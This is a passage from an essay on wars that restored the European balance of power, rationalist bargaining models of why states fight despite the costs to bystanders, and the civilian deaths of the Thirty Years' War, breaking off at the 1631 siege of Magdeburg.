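# Wars that restored the balance of power, the bystanders they killed, and what they suggest about conflict among AI systems

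## What is a balance of power, and which wars restored it?

A balance of power is a distribution of power among states in which no single state can dominate all the others. Writers in the Italian city-states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries described their politics this way, and European governments continued to do so until the middle of the twentieth century. The great powers were the few states strong enough to threaten or protect all the rest. They included France, Britain, Austria and Spain for long stretches, later Russia and Prussia (Germany from 1871), and later still the United States and Japan. Several times, one great power seemed close to hegemony, the dominance of one actor over all the others in a system. Coalitions of the other powers fought it, and Europe remained a continent of many states. These wars were among the largest of their age, and they killed large numbers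 of people who had neither chosen nor fought in them.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Writers use "balance of power" in at least three senses and often shift between them. The first is a state of affairs in which no power is "preponderant and can lay down the laws to others". This is Hedley Bull's definition in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a standard work on international order, as quoted in the Saass22 Wiki, a collection of reading notes. Such a balance depends on who could defeat whom. It can exist without anyone having planned it, and people can benefit from it without noticing. *Balance of Power*, Campbell and Burns's survey of the idea in American foreign policy, gives the example of the nineteenth-century United States, whose security ultimately depended on an equilibrium in Europe that Americans hardly thought about.

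"Balance of power" can also mean a policy, better called balancing, of arming or forming alliances to stop a stronger actor from dominating. Britain did this when it joined one coalition after another against France. Balancing does not guarantee a balance of power, because a government may act too late or lose.

Finally, "balance of power" can mean the supposed tendency of a system of states to return to a balance whatever its members intend. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, gives the usual reasoning. When one great power shows signs of trying to dominate, the others fear for their own security and ally against it. Every great power can foresee this response, so none has much reason to try. The theory would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Little concedes that the prophecy has sometimes failed, since Napoleon and Hitler both tried to dominate and it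 took overwhelming coalitions to defeat them. In those cases, any tendency toward balance worked through war rather than deterrence. The tendency has an even weaker record outside modern Europe. Rome absorbed the Hellenistic kingdoms one by one, and the state of Qin absorbed its rivals in ancient China.

Little also describes a pattern in which two rival alliances face each other with no would-be hegemon. Both sides arm against each other, and both can call their conduct defensive.

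Campbell and Burns think the phrase "balance of power" owes much of its appeal to its vagueness. If a balance will come about anyway, it seems sensible to work for it, and if governments work for it, it will come about more readily. This circular reasoning obscures the fact that a government that goes to war "for the balance" could have accepted the new distribution of power instead. Campbell and Burns ask at what point it should, and a tendency toward balance, even if real, does not answer that question.

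### What the balance was for

Some scholars have thought that the purpose of a balance of power is peace. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, summarised the theory as a claim that equilibrium is the best way both to prevent violent conflict and to protect the independence of states that lie close together. He added that states could reach equilibrium peacefully, for instance through compensation, which gave the other states a similar share when one gained territory.

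Bull ranked the purposes differently. He held that the chief function of the balance is to preserve the system of states by preventing one power from turning it into a world empire. Peace comes second, and if only war can stop a state from becoming dominant, preserving the balance requires war. Garret Wilson, in a review of *The Anarchical Society*, identifies the same point as central. Bull also credited local balances with protecting weaker states from absorption by stronger neighbours, and the general balance with creating the conditions in which other institutions, including diplomacy, international law and war itself, could work. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, reads him as saying that all these institutions depend on the balance.

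Edward Vose Gulick's *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955) treats war as one instrument of balance-of-power policy, alongside others such as alliances and compensation. Campbell and Burns write that in the eighteenth century the threat of war maintained the balance, and sometimes a war was needed to restore it.

The two accounts of the balance's purpose lead to different judgements of the same events. If the balance exists to keep the peace, every great war counts against it. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, judged it this way and blamed it for "innumerable and fruitless wars". If it exists to keep the system of states alive, a great war that ends with several independent powers still standing counts as a success, however many people it killed. Campbell and Burns note that critics such as Burke saw the real purpose as liberty, since it is odd to go to war to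 preserve peace. A government going to war has to believe that continued peace would lead to something worse, and loss of freedom is the most persuasive candidate. But the freedom at stake was primarily that of states, and not always of all states. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, each taking a share so that none would gain on the others, which preserved the balance among the three but eliminated Poland as a state.

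### General wars and Levy's list

Scholars have several names for the wars in which the whole distribution of power is at stake: hegemonic war, global war, systemic war, world war. The American political scientist Jack Levy prefers "general war", because the term carries the fewest assumptions. In outline it means a war that draws in most of the great powers and in which dominance over the system is at stake. Levy, in *Theories of General War* (1985), tightened this into tests that a historian can apply:

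- For at least one side, a major victory must be a real possibility, and it must be likely to make that side the new leading power or at least to overthrow the existing one.
- At least half of the great powers must take part. Levy takes wide participation as a sign that governments saw a serious threat to the system.
- The great powers must lose more than 1,000 soldiers in battle for every million inhabitants of Europe.

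The test of victory depends on what a war could have done to the system, so we can apply it without knowing what statesmen privately wanted. This matters most for 1914. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany sought world domination from the start, while an older standard view holds that no government intended a major war. Under Levy's definition, the First World War qualifies either way if a German victory would have made Germany dominant.

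Levy counted 64 wars between great powers over five centuries, of which 22 pass the threshold for battle deaths and only ten pass every test. The Ottoman War of 1682–1699 had enough battle deaths, but only two great powers fought in it. The Korean War had more battle deaths in proportion to Europe's population, and four great powers took part. Levy leaves it out because its consequences for the system did not compare with those of the earlier defeats of Spain and France.

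The earliest of the ten is the war of the Dutch and their allies against Philip II of Spain, from 1585 to 1609. The other nine run from 1618 to 1945. Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reprints their dates from Levy.

| General war | Years | Feared as hegemon | What the settlement left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | The Habsburgs of Spain and Austria | A Holy Roman Empire of largely self-governing princes; France in Spain's place as the leading power |
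| Dutch War | 1672–1678 | France under Louis XIV | An independent Dutch Republic; a larger France |
| War of the League of Augsburg | 1688–1697 | France under Louis XIV | A France still strong, but without most of its recent conquests |
| War of the Spanish Succession | 1701–1713 | France, with a French prince on the Spanish throne | Separate French and Spanish crowns |
| War of the Austrian Succession (with the War of Jenkins' Ear) | 1739–1748 | France, in league with Prussia | Austria as a great power, minus most of Silesia |
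| Seven Years' War | 1755–1763 | No single power; France and Britain overseas, Prussia in Germany | Prussia intact; Britain ahead overseas |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | 1792–1815 | France | Five great powers, France among them |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | Germany | A defeated but largely whole Germany; no Austria-Hungary |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | Germany, with Japan in Asia | The United States and the Soviet Union, neither able to dominate the other |

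The two wars of the mid-eighteenth century are the weakest entries. Levy expected critics to object to them and answered that every great power fought in both. That meets the test of participation, but it is harder to name the state that was about to dominate Europe in 1756. The German historian Ludwig Dehio, whose account Levy summarises, looked for would-be hegemons and found six: Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon, the Kaiser's Germany and Hitler's. Neither mid-century war appears on his list. Dehio added an explanation of why all six failed, namely that each time a power at the edge of the contest, beyond easy reach of the continental armies, came in against them: first the Ottoman Empire, then Britain, then the United States. (Whether the wars in the table restored a balance, or merely ended with one, is a separate dispute.)

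### Other lists

Nye, in *Old Wars Future Wars*, also counts ten general wars, but says historians disagree on which of them reordered the system. *War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration* (1988) compares five definitions and finds disagreement about both which wars qualify and which criteria to use. The differences depend largely on whether a scholar focuses on armies or navies.

George Modelski, who studied the rise and fall of the world's leading sea powers, dated five periods of global war: 1494–1517, 1579–1609, 1688–1713, 1792–1815 and 1914–1945. His list omits the Thirty Years' War, which was mostly a land war in Germany. Immanuel Wallerstein, who studied the capitalist world economy, defined world wars as destructive land wars among almost all the military powers and counted three: 1618–1648, 1792–1815 and 1914–1945. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy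 of Structural Change*, follow Modelski closely, counting only conflicts that led to a new concentration of economic and military leadership in one state.

This last condition reverses the balance-of-power account. Levy sees a coalition defeating a state that tried to dominate Europe, while Rasler and Thompson see a war that installs a new leader, as with Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945. Goldstein attributes part of the disagreement to terminology. Levy's "leading power" is the state that threatens to dominate the Continent, while Modelski's "world leader" heads the coalition against it. Both accounts can be true, since Britain after 1815 could command the oceans and still be unable to dictate to Russia on land.

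Modelski, Wallerstein, and Rasler and Thompson all count the two world wars as one. Levy objected that they apply no consistent rule, since nobody merges the Dutch war against Spain with the Thirty Years' War, though only nine years separated them, less than half the gap between the world wars. His objection seems sound, but it makes little difference to a count of the dead. The disagreement over whether to include the Thirty Years' War matters more. Levy argues for including it because nearly all scholars who explain politics by power agree that by 1635, at the latest, it was mainly a fight over the European balance, even though it began as a religious and constitutional struggle inside the Holy Roman Empire.

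### Bystanders, and how to count them

A bystander is a person who has no part in the decision to fight or in the fighting. Bystanders include subjects of a warring state, citizens of a neutral or occupied one, and colonial subjects whose rulers went to war on another continent. Conscripts are not bystanders, because they fought, even though they had no say in the decision. Campbell and Burns observe that foreign policy in the eighteenth century was largely a matter for rulers, who could use their states' resources for their own aggrandisement. Almost everyone in Europe in 1618 or 1701 therefore had no say. Voters are harder to classify. By 1914 some adult men could vote for the parliaments that approved the money for war, which gave them, but not their children, a small share in the decision.

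Bystanders die in war in different ways, and the differences matter for blame. Some deaths are intended, as when soldiers massacre the people of a town or a government sets out to exterminate a population. Others are incidental, meaning that nobody intends them but they result from the way armies fight or supply themselves. For example, an army eats a district's grain and spreads typhus from one billet to the next, and villagers die the following winter, after the soldiers have left. An authority can also allow deaths through neglect, when it knows that people are starving or sick and has the means to help, but puts the war first in using its ships, food or attention.

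The lines between these kinds of death are not always sharp. Suppose an army besieges a city and its commander cuts off the food. If he does this to kill the inhabitants, he seeks their deaths. If he wants only to make the garrison surrender, and townspeople starve too, their deaths are incidental, though he could surely foresee them. If the city's governor has a full granary and keeps it shut to refugees, those who starve die of neglect.

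Military records don't list the civilians who die of hunger and disease in a war, so historians estimate these as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the war. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 3,000 die in an ordinary year. Two armies fight there, 500 soldiers die, and the survivors take the cattle and seed corn when they leave. Over the next twelve months, 9,000 inhabitants die. The count of battle deaths is 500, but there are 6,000 excess deaths among the inhabitants, nearly all of whom could have died without encountering a soldier. The excess-death figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

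Levy's figures for battle deaths include only the losses of great powers, as Goldstein notes when reprinting them in *Data Analysis 3*. For the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1973, they include 56,000 deaths, all American, because Vietnam was not a great power. The figures are useful for comparing the scale of fighting between great powers across five centuries, but they exclude bystanders.

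## Why do powers in balance fight, and why do outsiders' deaths not stop them?

In a balance of power no state can expect to conquer all the others, and everyone who fights a great war loses soldiers and money. Governments know this before they start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, treats their decision to fight anyway as the central puzzle about war. Whatever a war eventually settles, the two sides could have agreed on the same result beforehand and avoided the losses. Each government may have expected to gain more than it lost, but that doesn't explain the war, since a deal could have gained it even more. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they fail to reach a settlement that would leave both sides better off.

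### The deals that beat war

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War also causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured in the same units as the prize.

- By fighting, A can expect p − a, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than that.
- By fighting, B can expect 1 − p − b. If A's peaceful share is x, B gets 1 − x, which is better than war for B whenever x is below p + b.
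- Any x between p − a and p + b therefore beats war for both.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so some deal exists whenever war costs anything.

If two powers are equal, with p = 0.5 and a = b = 0.1, each expects 0.4 from war, and both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays the same width. Greater strength gets A a better deal but doesn't affect whether a deal exists, so equality of power alone neither secures peace nor endangers it.

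The result assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling with their own survival (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that the prize can be divided. A throne is hard to divide, and European states fought over the Spanish one from 1701 to 1713. Fearon answers that states can usually add money or concessions elsewhere to even out a deal. Robert Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that if a war would give each side an even chance of the throne after many deaths, a coin toss would give them the same chance without the deaths. But the loser of the toss could still go to war.

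### Secrets and bluffs

Governments know more about their own armies and resolve than their rivals do. If each side is certain of victory, each expects 0.9 from war, and no split of the prize can satisfy both. In principle, they could share their information and find the range of splits that both prefer to war. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a good deal, and a state gets a better one if it seems stronger or more determined than it is.

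Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. B will give in to a demand for 0.6 in either case. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only if its costs are high. If they are low, B fights, and A expects 0.4 from the war. Demanding 0.9 therefore gets A 0.65 on average, which is more than 0.6, so A accepts an even chance of war. B could announce that its costs are low, but it would say the same if they were high, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves a general version of this for announcements that cost nothing to make. Costly steps, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

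In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan could hardly correct them without revealing how it planned to fight.

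Powell doubts that secrets are enough to explain why states fight. In most models that explain war by secrets, a government that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede enough to avoid war, because peace would spare it the losses of fighting. But in the 1930s Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and became readier to fight as it learned what they were. Long wars are also hard to explain by secrets, since after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do.

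### Deals that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem occurs when a deal better than war fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even if neither side has secrets. The standard case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, and each state values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. Owning the whole prize forever is then worth 10. As before, war costs each side a tenth of that, which is 1, and the winner keeps everything. The chances are even this year, so A and B can each expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting. An even split forever would be worth 5 to each.

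From next year, however, A would win with probability 0.8. B could then expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so A could cut B's share to 0.1 a year and B would accept it. B can foresee this. A can give B at most all of this year's income, worth 1, and the 0.1 a year that follows is worth another 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, while fighting now is worth 4. B attacks, and both sides lose the 5 they could have had.

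Fearon's general condition for the attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. B fights because it fears the peace terms that a stronger A will impose, even if it has no fear that A will ever attack.

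The shift in power needed to cause war depends on who sets those terms. In the example the rising state sets them, and a rise in its chances of winning from 0.5 to 0.57 would be enough. Powell also works through a case more favourable to peace, in which the declining state makes the offers and so keeps everything that war would have destroyed. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when the rise in A's chances, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ must exceed 0.25. For example, if A's chances will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, B would have to leave A 0.64 of the prize later and keep 0.36, while fighting now would give B 0.4 on average.

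In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell states the general rule that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the total amount a peaceful deal would save. He concedes that this seems to require a very large shift, and that a state can offset part of its decline by spending more on arms.

Surprise attack creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who dare not turn their backs on each other. If striking first greatly improves a state's odds, a state that waits gives its rival the advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note that this amounts to a large and rapid shift in power.

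Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the fear of a surprise attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. He doubts that this worry caused the war by itself, but it made them more willing to take risks. He also uses the commitment problem to explain compensation, in which a state let its rivals grow alongside it, which gave them less reason to attack it early. In the partitions of Poland, three powers reassured one another this way by each taking Polish territory.

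Keeping a balance also costs money every year, and Powell shows that this expense can be a reason for war. A state that can deter its rival indefinitely may still decide that one war would be cheaper than permanent readiness. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that they might have to consider starting a war at a time they chose.

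None of this makes it possible to predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance.

### Power transition theory

Many writers on the balance of power expect rough equality to deter attack, because no state can count on winning. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite. In his power transition theory, the world's states form a pyramid with one dominant power at the top. He argued that peace is safest when the states that benefit from the existing order are far stronger than those that resent it, and that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up with the leader.

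The bargaining model supports neither side of this argument, since the range of acceptable deals is as wide at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.8. It does support Organski's focus on changes in relative power. Two states that have been equal for fifty years have no reason for preventive war, while a state whose lead is shrinking fast may have one long before its rival catches up. But Organski expected the challenger to attack, usually while it was still weaker, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state attacks. Critics also point out that nearly all the cases studied under Organski's theory are European and date from after the 1820s, and that its supporters have rarely shown from the historical record that governments fought for the reasons it gives.

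Armies and economies grow at different speeds, so a balance of power can hold on average over a century and still pass through periods when one of its members would rather fight now than later.

### Leaving the fighting to others

A further difficulty arises with more than two great powers, because stopping a would-be hegemon benefits all the others, but only those that fight suffer the losses. Suppose each of two threatened powers gains 0.3 if the would-be hegemon is stopped, and either could stop it alone at a loss of 0.2. Each gains a net 0.1 by acting and 0.3 if the other acts, so each has a reason to wait. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) calls this buck-passing, and adds that a power may also stand aside in the hope of coming out stronger while its rivals exhaust each other.

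Their main example is the 1930s. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. As the threat grew, some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Germany's opponents were late to balance against it, which gave it the chance to deal with them one at a time.

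A late war is also likely to be larger, though Christensen and Snyder do not make that argument when they set out the problem. A conqueror can use the soldiers, factories and harvests of the countries it has taken. The remaining powers need a bigger coalition to defeat it, and they have to fight across the territory it occupies, home to millions of people who had no part in the delay. The hope of facing an exhausted enemy is plausible unless the enemy wins its early wars quickly.

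Christensen and Snyder also describe the opposite mistake, chain-ganging, in which a power follows a reckless ally to war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. They think this happened in 1914, when governments believed that attackers had the advantage and that an ally might collapse within weeks, so they committed themselves early and without conditions. In the 1930s governments believed that defenders had the advantage and that an ally could safely be left to fight alone for a while. Christensen and Snyder think both beliefs were wrong. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) disputes the example of 1914 and the reasoning behind it, so their explanation of buck-passing in the 1930s is stronger than their explanation of 1914.

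### The cost to bystanders

Fearon's a and b are the costs that the two states bear themselves. The following extension of his model is original and meant only as an illustration. Let e be the cost that a war imposes on bystanders, in the same units as the prize. It is an external cost, meaning harm that a decision does to people whom the decision-makers need not consider.

A still expects p − a from war and B still expects 1 − p − b, so the range of deals that both prefer to war still runs from p − a to p + b. That range does not depend on e, so the deaths of outsiders make war neither more nor less attractive to either power. If e is 0, the total losses from a war between the two equal powers are 0.2. If e is 20, they are 20.2, about twenty times what the prize is worth. In both cases, A takes the same gamble when it does not know B's losses from fighting, and a declining B attacks just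 as readily.

Even a and b may overstate the losses that leaders weigh. Fearon thinks it very important in practice that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but he sets this possibility aside. A king who feels only a quarter of his country's losses behaves as if a were 0.025, and he ignores the other three-quarters as he ignores e.

Powell shows how a ruling group can prefer a war that is bad for its own state. Suppose that whoever rules A takes all of A's gains, and that the present rulers have a 0.5 chance of keeping power in peacetime. The best deal B will offer gives A 0.6 of the prize, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the rulers. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and A would have a 0.5 chance of winning the rest. If victory raised the rulers' chance of keeping power to 0.8, war would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 to them,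 so they would fight.

Even slight concern for outsiders can change the result. Let e be 20 again, so that bystanders lose twenty times the value of the prize, and let each government count one per cent of that loss as its own. This adds 0.2 to each government's cost of war and widens the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. In the example with secrets, A now does best by making a demand that B will accept whatever B's costs are, so the risk of war disappears. Preventive war takes more concern to stop. With the same bystander losses, the declining B still attacks if it counts one per cent of them, but not if it counts two per cent.

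Caring about bystanders is a disadvantage when only one side does it. If B gives weight to bystanders' deaths and A does not, A can demand 0.8 and get it. A government known to care about outsiders is easier to threaten, so it may try to hide its concern.

### Caring, needing and fearing

Harm to other people affects a government's decision only if it changes something the government values. The government may care about the victims for their own sake, need what they provide, or fear that somebody will punish it for harming them. These are the three possible restraints, and each works by turning part of e into a or b.

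Caring needs no enforcement and protects even the poor and powerless, but it tends to weaken with distance. A ruler may care about his own subjects but very little about his enemy's, or about people in a colony he has never seen.

Needing people is a more dependable reason to spare them, for as long as the need lasts. A prince who lives on his peasants' taxes loses income when they die, so he has a selfish reason to keep armies off his land. He has no such reason to spare his rival's peasants. Their harvest feeds the rival's army, so burning it may help him win, and he then gains from harming bystanders. An army passing through a district needs only the grain already grown there, so it has no such reason to spare the people who would sow the next crop.

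Fear restrains a warring power only if someone is both able and willing to punish it. Subjects can revolt, voters can remove a government, and a neutral power can enter the war on the other side. Most bystanders can do little by themselves, so they rely on a protector. In a general war, most of the states strong enough to protect them are already fighting and have their own reasons to put victory first.

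## What did the Thirty Years' War do to the people of the Holy Roman Empire?

The Holy Roman Empire was a federation of about 300 principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities, covering what is now Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic and some neighbouring lands. Since 1440 its emperors had all come from the Habsburg family, another branch of which ruled Spain. When the war began in 1618, perhaps 15 million people lived in the German parts of the Empire. By the time it ended in 1648, most estimates suggest that this population had fallen by between 15 and 40 per cent, with battle accounting for very little of the loss.

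### How a revolt became a contest over Habsburg power

In May 1618 Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of their king's Catholic representatives out of a castle window. The king of Bohemia, Ferdinand, was a Habsburg who had already stamped out Protestantism in the Austrian province of Styria, and the nobles expected him to do the same in Bohemia. In 1619 they deposed him and offered the crown to Frederick V of the Palatinate, a Calvinist prince from the Rhineland. Ferdinand became emperor within days. With help from Spain and Bavaria he crushed the revolt in 1620, and the fighting moved to Frederick's lands, which lay across the route Spain used to send troops against the Dutch.

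Foreign kings then kept the war going. Christian IV of Denmark, who was also a prince of the Empire, entered the war against the emperor in 1625 and gave up in 1629. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed on the Baltic coast in the summer of 1630. From 1631 France paid Sweden to fight, and in 1635 it entered the war openly.

France took sides to balance the power of the Habsburgs, whose lands lay to its north, east and south. Religion can't explain its choice. Louis XIII was a Catholic king with a cardinal, Richelieu, as his chief minister, and he had spent much of the 1620s fighting his own Protestant subjects, yet he allied with Lutheran Sweden and the Calvinist Dutch against the two Catholic Habsburg monarchies.

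The motive is harder to isolate elsewhere. In *The Thirty Years War*, a discussion among five historians, Lind, Haude and colleagues (2018) name three sources of tension before 1618: hostility between the churches, quarrels over the Empire's constitution, and fear of the Habsburgs. The first two explain the Bohemian revolt better than the third. They also explain much of the alarm in 1629, when Ferdinand ordered Protestants to return church property they had taken since the 1550s. Protestants stood to lose land, and princes of both faiths had reason to ask whether an emperor could settle such a matter alone. Gustavus presented himself as the protector of Protestants, but his most substantial complaint that year was that the emperor had lent troops to his enemies in Poland. He warned that if nobody stopped the emperor, "we will all be sent to America to boil sugar". Levy judges that the war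 was mainly about the European balance of power by 1635 at the latest, which fits France well but is a poor explanation of the Bohemian revolt in 1618.

Christoph Kampmann, a contributor to the discussion, finds the Latin word *praevenire* (to forestall) throughout the warring parties' private deliberations. The Bohemian rebels in 1618, the Palatinate in 1619 and the emperor in 1624–25 and 1629 all believed that their enemies were waiting for a good moment to strike and that they should act first. None of them felt ready for war, and they never stopped negotiating. This looks more like the fear behind preventive war and surprise attack than a failure to communicate.

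They also knew that war would harm other people. In his published declaration against the Bohemians, Ferdinand predicted death, ruin and atrocities. Another contributor, Anuschka Tischer, concludes that the opposing parties accepted these consequences, though none of them imagined how bad things would become.

### Armies that lived off the land

The rulers who fought this war raised armies they could not pay. Lack of money usually pushes governments towards peace, but Gunner Lind argues that here it made the war harder to stop than to continue, because the armies lived partly on grain and cash taken from the people around them and partly on debts to their own soldiers. In terms of the bargaining model, commanders were shifting some of their own costs of war onto bystanders, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

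Armies supported themselves mainly through the contribution, a forced levy. A commander set a sum for each community near his troops, and local leaders had to collect it in coin or goods. The system grew out of "fire-money", which villages paid so that soldiers would not burn them down. Some communities owed tens of thousands of thalers a month for several months or a few years.

Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, asks why this led to mass death when in principle it need not have. A community could spread a contribution among its members, and paid soldiers could buy food. The armies were also not too large for the country to feed. At the end of the war they numbered about 210,000 men, less than 2 per cent of the pre-war German population. Women, children, servants and traders travelled with them, by one account up to five for every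 soldier, and an army of 30,000 needed perhaps 6,000 horses just for its wagons. Even so, the military historian Martin van Creveld calculated that 60,000 men marching through well-farmed country would need only a small share of its produce.

From these figures, we would expect hunger only where an army stayed for a long time or arrived soon after another. The Baltic coast was such a place. Early in 1629 the imperial commander Wallenstein reported from the island of Rügen that his troops were eating dogs and cats and starving peasants were drowning themselves in the sea.

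Outram thinks hunger spread much further because relations between soldiers and civilians broke down. To collect levies in an orderly way, an army had to hold a territory and build an administration there. Gustavus needed two years to set one up, and two years after that, in 1634, the Swedes lost the battle of Nördlingen and began a long retreat. Commanders had also recruited mercenaries with promises of plunder, and men punished for taking it might desert. Few of these soldiers had any ties to the people they robbed, and one Bavarian regiment included Italians, Poles, Greeks, Scots and Irish. Soldiers began to destroy the food and livestock they could not carry away. Peasants mutilated the plunderers they caught, and soldiers burned villages in revenge.

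The historian John Theibault traced this decline in the principality of Hesse-Kassel. Imperial troops arrived in 1623 under Count Tilly, who negotiated an ordinance with the local ruler on what villages had to supply. The soldiers plundered, but they mostly took what an army needed. By 1626 the civil administration was bankrupt, and soldiers killed four civilians, the first such killings on record there. The parish of Grandenborn buried 187 people in 1626, having buried no more than 25 in any year since 1598. From then on, villagers fled as soon as they heard troops were coming, and by the late 1630s a civilian whom soldiers caught in the open could expect to die.

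Not every community went this way. A reviewer of Sigrun Haude's *Coping with Life during the Thirty Years War* (2021) writes that after the early years armies routinely negotiated terms with the places they occupied or crossed. A bargain with one regiment did not bind the next, however. The reviewer also points out that failed protection is much easier to see in the records than protection that worked. Relying on villages like Grandenborn may therefore overstate how often protection failed.

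### Hunger, plague and flight

In 1890 Gottfried Lammert published an enormous catalogue of deaths from disease, hunger and military action in German towns and villages during the war. Outram sampled one in four of the page references in the catalogue's index of places and sorted the reports by cause.

| Reported cause, 1618–1648 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | 224 | 64% |
| Hunger | 43 | 12% |
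| Typhus and similar fevers | 15 | 4% |
| Military action | 9 | 3% |
| Smallpox, measles and similar | 9 | 3% |
| Dysentery | 8 | 2% |
| Unknown or other | 40 | 12% |

The table counts outbreaks, some of which killed far more people than others. Lammert was mainly interested in disease, which may have inflated its share, while Outram classed any report that mentioned both plague and hunger as hunger. Plague would probably still rank first without these biases.

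Parish registers also record few violent deaths of civilians. In the Bavarian town of Landsberg am Lech, Swedish soldiers murdered 30 people in 1632–33. The registers record 40 killings by soldiers in Bayreuth and seven in Weiden. Some commanders starved towns on purpose, and Augsburg buried nearly 11,000 people in 1634–35, when it was under siege for six months. But most sieges ended sooner, through surrender, assault or relief, and the great majority of civilian deaths in this war were incidental.

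Plague passed from rats to people through fleas, and neither rats nor fleas travel far on their own. Soldiers carried fleas in their clothes and bedding from one billet to the next, and refugees carried them into towns and home again. Towards the end of the war, army traffic may have used as many horses as all of Germany's ordinary road transport. Hunger probably made little difference to who caught plague, since the well-fed died of it too. Typhus spread through body lice where people huddled together in the cold without washing, as in army camps and crowded refuges.

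The worst epidemic lasted from 1632 to about 1639. It began in the south and moved north and east, roughly as the armies did. Edward Eckert examined about 800 parish registers from these years, and only five showed no serious rise in deaths. Losses often approached or passed 40 per cent of a region's people, whereas 10 to 15 per cent had counted as severe in earlier epidemics.

Civilians who fled from soldiers were often exposed to disease where they took refuge. Strasbourg counted 9,812 adult refugees in January 1622, and according to Lammert a fifth of them died within months. In March 1636 the authorities believed the city held 30,000 refugees. As famine took hold, the magistrates expelled them and banned the export of grain. An English embassy travelling up the Rhine that year sent food ashore at Mainz, and people fought over it so hard that some fell into the river.

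Some of these deaths would have happened without the war. Plague had returned to central Europe about once a decade. In 1630–31 it killed an average of 40 per cent of the inhabitants of 17 northern Italian cities, none of which was besieged in the war then under way in the region. There was also a period of exceptional cold and repeated harvest failures, according to *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*. Outram used computer simulations of populations subject to epidemics and famine, and found that over fifty years of peace the population might have fallen by as much as 37 per cent or grown by as much as 3 per cent. He takes the midpoint, a loss of 17 per cent, as a rough guide. The range is too wide to show much about how many deaths the war caused, since its worst case nearly matches the highest estimates of the actual loss.

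The timing of the hunger is better evidence that the war was to blame. Reports of hunger rose sharply before the great harvest failure of 1635. In 1634, by Lammert's account, harvests were sufficient only in "areas spared by troops and mice". England's population, by comparison, grew by an estimated 3.5 per cent between 1639 and 1651, despite several years of civil war. Outram acknowledges that the English wars were shorter and the country richer, but he gives more weight to the ties between soldiers and civilians and the absence of mercenaries, which left people with less reason to flee.

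### Magdeburg, 1631

Magdeburg, a Protestant trading city on the Elbe, is the main exception to the rule that soldiers killed few civilians directly. It had about 30,000 inhabitants, according to the Otto-von-Guericke-Gesellschaft's *Magdeburg zur Zeit Otto von Guerickes*, and had tried to stay neutral. But the emperor meant to install his young son as its archbishop, and the citizens expected him to force Catholicism on them, so they allied with Gustavus, who sent an officer, Dietrich von Falkenberg, to organise the defence. Tilly besieged the city in spring 1631. The council considered surrender, but according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The "Magdeburg Wedding"*, Gustavus's representative falsely promised that a Swedish army was about to arrive. The council was still debating on 20 May when the attackers came over the wall.

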